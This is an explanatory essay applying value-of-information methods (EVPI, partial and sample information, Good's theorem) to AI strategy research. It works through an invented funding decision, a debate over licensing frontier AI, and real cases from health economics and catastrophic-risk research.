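# Value-of-information models applied to AI strategy research

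## The decision that strategy research is meant to improve

AI strategy research is the study of which goals and interventions people should pursue to make artificial intelligence go well. It does not include carrying out the interventions. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is technical safety work, while asking whether the next million dollars should go to that work or to lobbying for a new law is strategy research. The people who use this research decide on an allocation, meaning a division of money, staff or attention among interventions.

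A value-of-information model estimates what strategy research is worth. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it, so the model has to start by specifying who is choosing, what the options are, and which option they would pick if they learned nothing more. Statisticians and engineers worked out the method around 1960 for problems like bidding on a contract. It fits AI strategy less well, because people who study AI policy disagree about whether some of the main proposals would help at all, while a bidder knows that profit is good.

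80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a career guide, calls the broadest form of this work macrostrategy. Examples include sketching how a period of very rapid AI progress might unfold and asking what a good future would look like. The guide estimates that "probably only dozens" of people do dedicated work of this kind on AI. Whether a funder should pay for more of these researchers depends on which decisions they could improve.

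### Does licensing help or harm?

A funder might, for example, be deciding whether to pay for a campaign to require licenses for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Lawfare describes a licensing system in which developers would have to register with a government body and follow certain practices while training and deploying their models. Regulators would no longer wait to act until a model is in use.

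The case for licensing relies on comparisons with other dangerous industries. *AI governance and strategy*, a list of open research questions, cites air travel, nuclear power, finance and pharmaceuticals as fields where government regulation reduced accident rates. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar comparison in June 2026. According to the summary of his newspaper column in AInauten's *Stuart Russell fordert KI-Lizenzen vor dem Chernobyl-Moment der Frontier-Modelle* (2026), he wants companies to obtain licences and meet minimum safety standards before they build and release frontier systems. The record of these industries is decent evidence that regulators can make a technology safer, but weaker evidence that they can do so when the hazard is software that people can copy across borders.

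Castro (2026) addresses that difference in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He argues that foreign developers will keep producing frontier models, and that anyone will be able to get the open-weight ones (models whose parameters the developer publishes) online. American firms would bear the burden of pre-approval while determined attackers found similar capabilities elsewhere. He also expects delays, since AI development cycles often last months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. He expects officials to use their power over releases for political ends. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* also warns that a licensing regime can end up protecting incumbent companies from competition.

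These objections support different conclusions. If Castro is right only about foreign models, licensing does little good, and the funder should spend the money elsewhere. If he is also right about political abuse, licensing might leave the world worse off, and the funder might want to pay people to oppose it. In the second case, the intervention's sign is in doubt, meaning whether it is better or worse than not doing it. Such doubt is common in the field. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson quote Nick Bostrom's remark in *Superintelligence* that for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign".

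Whether an action helps or harms also depends on what would happen otherwise, and in the United States that changed during 2026. The Center for American Progress describes the change in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An executive order of June 2 disclaimed any mandatory licensing. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Foundation for American Innovation complains in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* attributes this improvised approach to the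 lack of actual regulation.

A campaign for a licensing statute in 2026 competes with informal control at least as much as with free release. Some of Castro's objections, especially political favouritism, also apply to informal control, perhaps with more force. The Center for American Progress fears that a president with unchecked control over releases will abuse it, but still wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Those positions are consistent, but they suggest that "licensing" covers several interventions, some of which may help and others harm, and that a study of one bill would be more useful to a funder than a study of licensing in general.

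### Questions about time

Other strategy questions concern when to act and what to leave for later. *Which questions can't we punt* argues for working first on the early part of the transition to advanced AI, even where later problems matter more, because AI systems will at some point multiply humanity's capacity for strategy research. The essay puts the end of the early period roughly at a hundredfold increase in that capacity, and its rough guess is that this will take five years, with a range of perhaps 1.5 to 15. On this reasoning, work done today on the governance of space would add very little to what researchers could produce later, unless someone has to decide about it before the extra capacity arrives.

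A reader commenting on *Which questions can't we punt* accepted the logic but doubted the certainty behind it. If there is only a 50% chance that the large amount of later work on a question comes before anyone needs the answer, today's work keeps about half its expected value. The simple version of the argument, which treats that timing as certain, leaves it with something like a hundredth.

How long policies last is another question of this sort. *AI governance and strategy* points to a paper by Freitas-Groff with causal estimates of policy persistence, which he considers important for prioritising among interventions in AI governance. If a licensing law lasts for decades, it has more time to do good or harm. Learning that laws persist therefore makes it more important to know whether licensing does more good than harm, but doesn't help determine whether it does.

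### Five kinds of research

A good answer about licensing would draw on several types of research, including strategy research. Rozendal and colleagues define strategy research as high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal, and distinguish it from four other types of research. They wrote with existential risk in mind, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, and they treat AI strategy as the branch concerned with AI. The third column of the table gives their examples, and the last column applies their categories to licensing.

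| Type | What it asks | Example from Rozendal and colleagues | A licensing counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values research | What should we value? | Which moral outlook leads to the goal of minimising existential risk | How much does safety matter against wide access to AI? |
| Strategy research | Given the goal, how can we best achieve it? | How to divide resources among existential risks | Does a licensing campaign do more good than other uses of the money? |
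| Tactics research | Given the plan, how should we execute it? | How to foster trust between the US and Chinese governments on AI | Which legislators should the campaign approach first? |
| Informing research | What is the world like? | How large the various risks are, and how soon they might arrive | How far do foreign models lag behind American ones? |
| Improvement research | How can other research get better? | What role intuitions should play in moral philosophy | How can anyone estimate the effects of a law that nobody has tried? |

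These categories overlap in practice. Rozendal and colleagues call the boundary between strategy and tactics gradual, and they prefer a broad definition that counts informing research as strategy research when it is done to help answer a strategy question. Macrostrategy overlaps with values research on the question of what a good future would be. Global priorities research, which compares problems across all causes to determine which deserve resources first, overlaps with both values and strategy research.

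The scheme is good at showing what happens when somebody skips a level. A campaigner who hasn't worked out a strategy still has an implicit one, and Rozendal and colleagues give the recognisable example of trying to persuade influential people of whatever seems important. Acting on that rule can do damage, because a clumsy approach to the wrong officials may make a government less willing to take a risk seriously. Their essay then argues that strategy research deserves priority, partly through a model of how the marginal value of each type of research changes as a field matures. They wrote it for Convergence, an organisation founded to do strategy research, so they had a stake in that conclusion, but the classification is useful whether or not one accepts it.

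### Credence, expected value and updating

A decision model needs beliefs expressed as probabilities, which are called credences. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that licensing frontier AI would be beneficial thinks it more than twice as likely to help as to harm. Nobody can calculate such a credence from past frequencies, because there have been too few licensing regimes for frontier AI.

Managers faced this difficulty before AI, because they had to act on uncertainties for which no sample data existed. Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis* that his colleagues at Columbia violently opposed judgmental probabilities. At Harvard Business School, he and Robert Schlaifer thought an expert's considered judgement better than nothing, and in 1961 they published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a reference work built on such probabilities. They and their students also collected probabilities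 from design engineers and marketing specialists, many at DuPont and Ford, and found that the experts were overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it about a third of the time. The evidence is one man's recollection of fieldwork, but it gives a reason to be wary of credences about AI, where the outcomes that forecasters could learn from arrive late or never.

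The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. It is an average, so it may not be one of the possible outcomes. For example, a bet that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $5 but never pays $5.

Updating means revising a credence in light of evidence. Bayes' rule calculates the new credence from the old one, called the prior, and the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Evidence that is equally likely under each hypothesis doesn't change the credence, however interesting it is. The invented decision below provides numbers for trying the rule.

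### An invented funding decision

A funder can spend $100 million either on default grants, meaning the grants it would make anyway, or on scaling up an intervention called X. The default grants would yield 100 units of good, where one unit is the good done by $1 million of default grants. Scaling up X would yield 200 units if X is beneficial and minus 100 if it is harmful. The funder's credence is 0.7 that X is beneficial and 0.3 that it is harmful. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for licensing or any other real programme.

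The expected value of X is

0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × (−100) = 140 − 30 = 110 units.

Default grants are worth 100, so a funder who maximises expected value picks X.

The margin is small compared with the possible gains and losses. If X is beneficial, the funder does 100 units better than with default grants. If X is harmful, the funder does 200 units worse than with default grants, and 100 units worse than if the money had stayed in the bank. Some funders would reject X because of the 30% chance of doing harm, but the funder in this example cares only about the average outcome.

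It also distinguishes the sign of X, which is whether X is better than doing nothing, from whether X is worth funding. An intervention certain to yield 50 units would have a positive sign, but the funder should still turn it down because default grants do twice as much good.

Suppose a researcher runs a small trial of X to look for a warning sign that appears in 40% of cases where an intervention like X is beneficial and 80% of cases where it is harmful. Out of 100 situations like the funder's, X is beneficial in 70 and harmful in 30. The sign appears in 28 of the 70 and 24 of the 30, so X is beneficial in 28 of the 52 cases with the sign. A funder who sees the sign should lower their credence that X is beneficial from 0.7 to about 0.54. The expected value of X then drops to about 62 units, and default grants become the better choice. If the trial shows no warning sign, X is beneficial in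 42 of the remaining 48 cases, so the funder's credence should rise to 0.875.

### When a result matters

The central idea of value-of-information analysis is that research has value for a decision only if some possible result would change the choice. In that example, the trial could be worth its cost because one of its two results would lead the funder to move the $100 million from X to default grants, while the other would leave the choice unchanged.

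For comparison, a second invented study would examine the size of the benefit. The funder's estimate of 200 units is the average of two equally likely values, 190 and 210, and the study would reveal which is right. The expected value of X is 103 units if the benefit is 190 and 117 if it is 210. Both exceed 100, so the funder would pick X whatever the study found, and the study would be worth nothing to this decision even if it were careful, original and correct.

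Raiffa taught the structure as a tree with four steps. The decision-maker chooses an experiment, sees the result, chooses an act, and then learns the truth. Here the experiment is the study, the act is the allocation, and the truth is whether X helps or harms. For many AI questions, the last step may come decades later, if at all. *Information Value Theory* (1966), by the engineer Ronald Howard, explains how to calculate the value of seeing the result. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted it in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard objected that Claude Shannon's theory of information measures a message by probabilities alone, while a decision-maker also has to weigh consequences. On Shannon's measure, if losing all your assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information.

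Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract, unsure of its costs and of the lowest rival bid. He valued each piece of knowledge at what the company should pay a perfect clairvoyant for it, which is the most that any real study could be worth. The range of possible rival bids was twice as wide as the range of possible costs, yet knowing the rival bid was worth 27 times as much as knowing the costs. The company could use knowledge of the rival bid to control whether it won the contract, while knowing its costs only helped it avoid some unprofitable bids. Howard closed by remarking that the approach applied to establishing a research laboratory as much as to testing light bulbs.

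The condition is hard to meet in AI strategy because someone must be able to act on the result. Rozendal and colleagues raise the possibility that enough usable strategic knowledge already exists but too few people are willing and able to act on it, in which case money would do more good if spent on influence. 80,000 Hours warns aspiring macrostrategy researchers that they may struggle to get their work to decision-makers, though it also lists cases where researchers succeeded, such as Toby Ord, who contributed to a United Nations report after writing about existential risk. If a foundation's charter forbids it to fund lobbying, even the best study of licensing won't improve its own grants, but the study may still be valuable if it influences legislators who read it.

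## What a perfect answer would be worth

Suppose the invented funder could ask Howard's clairvoyant whether X is beneficial or harmful before spending the $100 million. With probability 0.7 the clairvoyant answers "beneficial", and the funder scales up X and gets 200 units. With probability 0.3 the answer is "harmful", and the funder makes default grants and gets 100. Before hearing the answer, the funder can therefore expect

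0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 140 + 30 = 170 units.

Without the clairvoyant, the funder picks X and expects 110 units. The difference of 60 units is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). This figure, like the rest of the decision, is invented for illustration.

The general formula is

EVPI = E[maxₐ V(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[V(a, θ)].

Here a is an option, θ stands for the unknown facts, V is the value of the option given those facts, and E is an average weighted by credence. The first term is the expected value if the funder learns the facts and then picks the best option. The second is the expected value if the funder has to pick one option before learning them. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) describes EVPI as the benefit a decision-maker can expect to lose by having to choose before knowing the facts. This gives a quick way to check the answer. The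 invented funder makes a mistake only if X is harmful, which has probability 0.3 and loses 200 units compared with default grants, so the EVPI is 0.3 × 200 = 60.

*Value of Information* (2017), a paper on research design, credits the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book. No real study can be worth more than a perfect answer, so a funder can turn down any study that costs more than the EVPI without assessing its quality.

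### How the value changes with credence and budget

A more confident funder gains less from a perfect answer. The table repeats the calculation with the same invented payoffs but other credences that X is beneficial.

| Credence that X is beneficial | Best choice now | Expected units now | Expected units with a perfect answer | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Default grants | 100 | 130 | 30 |
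| 0.50 | Default grants | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | Either | 100 | 167 | 67 |
| 0.70 | X | 110 | 170 | 60 |
| 0.95 | X | 185 | 195 | 10 |

At 0.95 a mistake would still lose 200 units, but its probability is only 0.05, so the EVPI falls to 10. The EVPI is highest at two thirds, where the options tie. A funder at 0.5 is as unsure as possible about whether X helps or harms, yet has less to gain from the answer than a funder at 0.7, which illustrates Howard's complaint about Shannon. The funder at 0.5 makes default grants, so the only possible mistake is missing a gain of 100.

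The value also depends on how much money the answer would direct. If returns are constant, so that ten times the money does ten times the good or harm, a funder with $1 billion has an EVPI of 600 units and a funder with $10 million has an EVPI of 6. Constant returns are a strong assumption for work such as a lobbying campaign, which can run out of good staff or persuadable legislators long before it has spent its money.

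Health economists similarly multiply the value per person by the number of people affected. *Value of Information Analysis Applied to the Economic Evaluation of Interventions* compares programmes to reduce juvenile delinquency, using 10,000 simulated versions of the facts. One programme had the highest average net benefit, but in some simulations another did better. The EVPI is the average net benefit of choosing the best programme in each simulation, minus the average net benefit of the programme that was best overall. It was €46,000 per adolescent, or €176 million for the 3,820 who were eligible. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, say the multiplier should include everyone the decision will affect, now and in future, and warn that this number is itself uncertain. For a licensing law, the equivalent would be the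 money and years of policy that depend on the answer, which nobody knows with much precision.

Producing those 60 units of good through default grants would cost $60 million, so a funder with spare money earmarked for such grants could pay up to that amount for the research. If the fee has to come out of the $100 million, the limit is about $35 million. At that price, the remaining $65 million, spent knowing the right answer, would do as much good as the whole $100 million spent without knowing it.

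### One unknown among several

Real decisions involve several unknowns, and a study usually addresses only some of them. Analysts use the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) for the expected gain from learning one unknown exactly while the rest stay uncertain. In the notation above, with φ for the fact learned,

EVPPI(φ) = E[maxₐ E[V(a, θ) | φ]] − maxₐ E[V(a, θ)].

The decision-maker learns φ, then picks the option that is best on average over everything still unknown. The earlier study of whether X's benefit was 190 or 210 units had an EVPPI of zero, because X was the better choice either way.

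Now suppose the range is wider, so that X's benefit, if it is beneficial, is equally likely to be 80 or 320 units. The average is still 200, so the funder still picks X and expects 110. If the funder learns that the benefit is 80, X is worth only 0.7 × 80 − 30 = 26, and default grants become the better choice. If it is 320, X is worth 194. A funder who will learn the size before choosing can therefore expect (100 + 194) / 2 = 147 units, so the EVPPI of the size is 37. The EVPPI of the sign is still 60. Learning both is worth 67, less than the sum of 97, because sometimes either answer alone would stop the funder from picking X when default grants are better. A funder who already planned to learn the sign would gain only 7 units from also learning the size.

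The sum can also be too low. If an intervention works only when two independent coin tosses match, knowing one toss doesn't help the funder decide, but knowing both tells the funder whether the intervention will work. Adding up separately estimated values for a list of AI strategy questions could therefore give a total far too high or far too low.

Jackson and colleagues deal with this by grouping unknowns. In their example, which models how many strokes a city would avoid by halving air pollution from traffic, four parameters describe how the risk of stroke rises with pollution. They value these four together because any new data on the relationship would probably improve the estimates of all four. A funder could likewise learn about both the sign and the size of the effect from a study of licensing in another industry, so in the invented decision the relevant ceiling for such a study would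 be 67.

*Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* lists three things that tend to make a single unknown valuable to learn: wide uncertainty about it, a strong influence on the options' net benefit, and uncertainty about which option is best. People often choose research topics by the first alone. The second invented example shows why the others matter, since learning the size of the benefit is worth less than learning the sign, even though the size varies by a factor of four.

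### Why free evidence is worth having

In all these calculations the value of information is zero or positive. This follows from a result the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, that a person who maximises expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse. On the theory of probability Ayer was attacking, the horse's chance of winning given only its jockey's name is as correct as its chance given everything the bettor knows. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the second.

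Others had made closely related arguments before him. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds one in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and the philosopher Brian Skyrms found another in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, states the theorem with a second part, that the gain is strictly positive if some result the decision-maker thinks possible would change the choice.

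The proof is short, and the invented decision already contains it. Split each option's expected value according to what the clairvoyant might answer.

| Option | Contribution if the answer is "beneficial" | Contribution if the answer is "harmful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 140 | −30 | 110 |
| Default grants | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Better option in each column | 140 | 30 | 170 |

A funder who doesn't ask has to pick one row and accept both of its entries, while one who asks can pick a row separately for each column. The funder who asks can't expect to do worse, because they can still pick the same row in both columns.

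The same argument works for any number of options and for evidence that only partly settles the question. Let f(a, k) be the part of option a's expected value that comes from cases where the evidence turns out to be k. Without looking at the evidence, the decision is worth maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k). Looking first makes it worth Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k). The second sum is at least as large as the first because, for each k, the best option does at least as well as the option chosen without looking. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income and may set a different tax regime in each state. If it picks the best regime for each state, total income can't be lower than under the best single regime for the whole country.

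The theorem is about expectations, so true evidence can still lead to a worse result. In an example from Pettigrew, the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so it's better to stay in. Someone who learns that it isn't raining expects 10 from going out, so they go out, but if the day is windy they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have had indoors. Before finding out whether it's raining, though, they expect 9.3 with the information and 8 without it.

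### What the theorem assumes

Ahmed and Salow point out that evidence is free only if getting it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunities. A two-year study of a licensing bill isn't free if the legislature votes in six months. Pettigrew notes that the framework can handle costs by subtracting them from the value of the evidence, but then the result may be negative, and the theorem no longer settles whether to gather the evidence.

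Gathering the information must also change nothing except the decision-maker's beliefs. More precisely, Ahmed and Salow require that the observation not affect any event on which an option's success depends. A funder who commissions a study of licensing may violate this condition by alerting the companies that would oppose a campaign.

The decision-maker must also expect to update correctly. In Pettigrew's example, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner says "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. You can take a bet that gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. At the start you refuse, because the bet has a negative expected value. After either answer, teal seems to have a probability of one half, so you accept. Asking therefore always leads you to accept a bet that you think is bad before you ask. Someone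 who considered when the owner says "teal or ochre" would know that the handkerchief was ochre, so the loss comes from taking the words at face value. Funders run a similar risk when they read an advocacy group's report without asking which findings the group would have left out.

Ahmed and Salow argue that a flawless reasoner could have the same problem. They imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance shows the hand's position to within one place. If the hand is at 53, the viewer can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so "even" seems more likely although the true position is odd. The same thing happens in reverse whenever the true position is even. Someone who looked and was then offered bets on odd and even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1 if it won, would buy the losing one every time. Ahmed and Salow concede that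 it isn't obvious whether perception works like this. For a funder, the handkerchief example is the bigger worry, because misreading selective evidence is an ordinary mistake.

The proof also requires a decision-maker who has precise credences and maximises expected value. The result can fail under some decision rules when credences are ranges. It can also fail for people who give extra weight to bad outcomes, as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows. So it may not apply to a funder who would reject X just because of its 30% chance of doing harm.

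Finally, the set of options has to stay fixed. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds when the decision-maker doesn't know which decision will come up, as long as they can list the possible decisions in advance and update on learning which one it is. This helps strategy researchers, who often don't know whether their work will inform a grant, a bill or a company policy. But the proof does not cover a study that reveals an option nobody had listed.

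### Asteroids, nuclear war and stockpiled food

In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) uses EVPI to study how much to spend on research before choosing between ways to reduce global catastrophic risks. These are risks of events that could severely harm or destroy civilisation worldwide. Barrett includes AI among them but calculates results only for asteroids, comets and nuclear war.

Health economists usually put benefits and costs on one scale by pricing the benefits. Jackson and colleagues cite the £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life that Britain's health service uses to guide decisions on new drugs. Barrett doubted that a price per life made sense for the end of civilisation, since published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity. He instead measured cost-effectiveness as the reduction in the annual probability of catastrophe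 per dollar. He treated every event above a certain threshold as equally bad, so the value of avoiding one cancels out in comparisons between ways of reducing the risk.

Barrett prices research at the cost that would make research plus the best measure only as cost-effective as the measure the funder would have picked without research. He multiplies the cost of that original measure by the ratio of the risk reduction with research to the risk reduction without it, then subtracts the cost of the measure chosen after research. With the expected values from the invented decision, this gives 100 × 170/110 − 100, or about $55 million. The result is below $60 million because each extra million dollars spent on X would yield 1.1 units.

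Barrett considered two measures. Tracking and redirecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years and would help only with objects that telescopes can see in advance. Storing a year's food for 7 billion people would cost $1.8 trillion, at 70 cents per person per day, and might help humanity survive any of the disasters in the model.

| Source of catastrophe | Assumed annual probability | Reduction from tracking | Reduction from food stocks |
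|---|---|---|---|
| Visible asteroids and comets | About 1 in 2 million, give or take a factor of two | 10–90% | 10–90% |
| Dark comets | From zero to 4 in 300,000, give or take a factor of two | None | 10–90% |
| Nuclear war | From zero to 1 in 1,000, most likely 1 in 10,000 | None | 10–90% |

Barrett's simulation drew values from these ranges 10,000 times and calculated each time which measure reduced more risk per dollar. Barrett ran the simulation once with nuclear war in the model and once without.

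| Result | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk reduction per dollar, tracking | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Average risk reduction per dollar, food stocks | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Preferred measure without research | Food stocks | Tracking |
| Chance that the other measure is really better | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

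Including nuclear war changed the preferred measure from tracking to food stocks because, on these assumptions, nuclear war is by far the largest risk and only food stocks reduce it. Including it also raised the value of research by making the choice closer. Without nuclear war, tracking is almost certainly better, so research would very rarely change the decision. With it, the choice depends heavily on how likely nuclear war is and how much the food would help, and there is a one in five chance that perfect information would show the initial choice to be wrong.

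The chance of switching rose about 200-fold, but the value of research rose only fivefold. Barrett's formula explains the gap. When the simulation uses the same draws before and after research, a run adds value only if the preferred measure changes. The $400 million must therefore come from about ten of the 10,000 runs, averaging roughly $400 billion each. Those runs are worth so much because the funder switches to a programme costing $1.8 trillion. Different random draws could have changed the $400 million a lot. The $2 billion comes from about 2,000 runs, so it depends much less on chance.

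The formula has a worse problem in AI policy, where an intervention like X might increase risk. Barrett's two measures can only reduce it. In the invented decision, the run-by-run version gives zero when X is beneficial, since the choice doesn't change. When X is harmful, it gives 100 × (100/−100) − 100, or minus $200 million. The average is minus $60 million, whereas the standard formula values the same answer at plus 60 units. The error in the derivation is to treat the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. A funder who doesn't know whether an intervention helps or harms should use the ordinary EVPI formula and work out a price afterwards.

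Barrett says his example uses "very simple, notional models" meant only to illustrate the method, so the $2 billion is not a recommended research budget. The example leaves out pandemics, for instance, though stored food might help there too, and it ignores budget limits. Barrett also acknowledges that no single well-funded actor mainly aims to reduce these risks cost-effectively.

The effect of scope doesn't depend on his numbers. EVPI is an upper limit only for the uncertainties and options in the model, and an analyst who left out nuclear war would have set the limit at a fifth of what the wider model gives. Widening a model can also lower the value of research. If the hypothetical funder had a third option certain to yield 150 units, that would be the best choice without research, and a perfect answer about X would be worth only 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 150 − 150 = 35 units, down from 60. Barrett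 recommends starting with a broad, shallow model that uses rough ranges and covers all the major risks and measures, then using value-of-information calculations to decide where to add detail.

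## What an imperfect study is worth

Howard's clairvoyant never makes mistakes, but researchers do. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from a particular study whose result may mislead. Its formula is

EVSI = E[maxₐ E[V(a, θ) | y]] − maxₐ E[V(a, θ)],

where y is the study's result and the outer average covers every result the decision-maker thinks possible. The formula has the same form as the one for partial perfect information, except that the decision-maker learns a fallible clue to the facts instead of one of the facts.

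To calculate the expected value of sample information (EVSI), a funder lists the study's possible results and the probability of each. For each result, the funder updates their credence and finds the option with the highest expected value. The average of those values, weighted by the probability of each result, is the expected value of deciding after the study. The EVSI is that average minus the expected value of the best option without the study.

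Suppose researchers study whether X is beneficial or harmful. Whichever is true, they have an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion and a 20% chance of reaching the wrong one. The payoffs and the credence of 0.7 are the same invented ones as before.

| Researchers' conclusion | Probability | New credence that X is beneficial | Expected units from X | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90 | 171 | X |
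| Harmful | 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38 | 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37 | 11 | Default grants (100) |

Before the study, the funder can therefore expect 0.62 × 171 + 0.38 × 100 ≈ 144 units. Choosing now is worth 110, so the EVSI is 34 units, compared with 60 for a perfect answer. The study's errors account for the difference of 26. In 6% of cases the funder scales up a harmful X and loses 200 units, which averages to a loss of 12. In another 14% the funder gives up a beneficial X and misses a gain of 100, which averages to a loss of 14.

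The study's cost must then be subtracted from the value of its information. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, a medical feasibility study, subtracts both the price of the research and the loss from delaying the decision, and calls the remainder the expected net gain. If the invented study cost $10 million that would otherwise go to default grants, and caused no delay, its net gain would be 24 units. The same calculation can help determine how large a trial should be, since extra patients reduce the chance of error but cost money.

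### How accurate the study has to be

If q is the probability that the study gets the sign right, its value to the invented funder is 130q − 70 units, or zero where that is negative. The study is worth nothing below 7/13, or about 54%. Above that, each percentage point of accuracy adds 1.3 units, so at 60% the study is worth 8 units. At 52%, a conclusion that X is harmful lowers the funder's credence from 0.70 to 0.68, which leaves X worth about 105 units, still more than default grants.

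How accurate a study must be to affect the decision depends on how confident the funder already is. At a credence of 0.9, an unfavorable result would change the choice only if the study is right more than 82% of the time, so the study that is right 80% of the time is worthless to that funder. At 0.95, the threshold is about 90%.

The phrase "whichever the sign" matters because a consultant who called every intervention beneficial would be right in 70% of cases like X, but nobody would learn anything from the advice. The funder therefore needs to know both of a study's error rates. If s is the share of harmful interventions that the study catches and f is the share of beneficial ones that it wrongly calls harmful, following its advice is worth 60s − 70f units. The small trial described earlier, whose warning sign appears in 80% of harmful cases and 40% of beneficial ones, is therefore worth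 48 − 28 = 20 units. An overly cautious researcher who caught every harmful intervention but also called half the beneficial ones harmful would provide 25 units, less than one who was right 80% of the time in both directions.

### Research on HIV self-testing in Malawi

In *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*, the health economists Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning to HIV self-testing in Malawi, asking what research on it would be worth to the country. They measured health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which count years of healthy life lost to illness or early death. On existing evidence, a self-testing programme would avert about 1.88 million DALYs over 50 years and cost $888 million. They assumed that other HIV services could avert one DALY for every $500, so the programme would displace services worth about 1.78 million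 DALYs. That left a net gain of about 108,000 DALYs, small enough that new evidence could easily erase it.

They considered two studies, one of the programme's cost per person and one of its outcomes, meaning the share of targeted people who get an HIV diagnosis within facility-based care. For each quantity, they took a probability distribution from a published review and used an existing model of the epidemic to estimate the programme's net benefit at different values. The programme would displace more health than it produced if it cost more than $9.98 per eligible person, or if it led to a diagnosis for fewer than 5% of them. The value of each study is the average loss Malawi would avoid by dropping the programme in those cases.

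| | Cost study | Outcomes study |
|---|---|---|
| Time until results | 1 year | 3 years |
| Chance of changing the decision | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| DALYs averted by research, ignoring the time it takes | 89,375 | 41,740 |
| The same, if the programme runs during the study | 66,380 | 12,376 |
| The same, if the programme waits for the study | 66,996 | −19,869 |

The cost study was worth more partly because it was quicker, but it was already worth twice as much before Woods and colleagues accounted for time. The two studies were equally likely to change the decision, but the mistakes the cost study would prevent were larger, averaging roughly 270,000 DALYs compared with 125,000 for the outcomes study. Accounting for the time until results then reduced the cost study's value by a quarter and the outcomes study's by 70%. If Malawi delayed the programme for three years to wait for the outcomes study,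 it would lose more health than the better decision could recover.

These figures, which are adjusted for delay, are upper limits because they assume that each study removes all uncertainty about the quantity it measures. A real costing study, with a finite sample, would be worth less. The figures also depend heavily on the $500. When Woods and colleagues replaced it with $138, an estimate for Malawi's general health spending, the programme was a bad use of money even on optimistic assumptions, and neither study had any value.

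Running a programme during a study only helps if someone can stop it afterwards. Woods, Rothery and colleagues warn in *Setting Research Priorities in Global Health* (2018) that withdrawal may be politically impractical, in which case the government has approved the programme and paid for research as well. A licensing law could easily have this problem.

### Funders who use the calculations

The Malawi study was a demonstration, and its authors say research funders do not routinely use such estimates. A few have tried them. In *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018) calculated the EVSI of nine proposed cancer trials and showed the results to the committee that decides which proposals go forward at SWOG, an American trials network. The committee changed its scores for eight of the nine, but no proposal moved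 from approval to rejection or the reverse. The trial with the highest estimate, $16.4 billion, had the worst score before the committee saw the figure and kept that score afterwards. Committee members also weighed factors such as feasibility and scientific strength, so this doesn't show that they were wrong, but the estimates clearly had little effect on which proposals they approved.

GiveWell, which directs donations to cost-effective charities, relies on such estimates more directly. In *How does research affect philanthropy?*, Brown works through a $2 million trial with a 30% chance of a positive result. Ordinary grants in the example are ten times as cost-effective as giving people cash, and a positive result would move $10 million a year for ten years from those grants to a programme that is 11 times as cost-effective as cash. After discounting later years, the trial is 12 times as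 cost-effective as cash, slightly better than spending the $2 million on ordinary grants. The small improvement per dollar is enough because a positive result would redirect fifty times the trial's cost.

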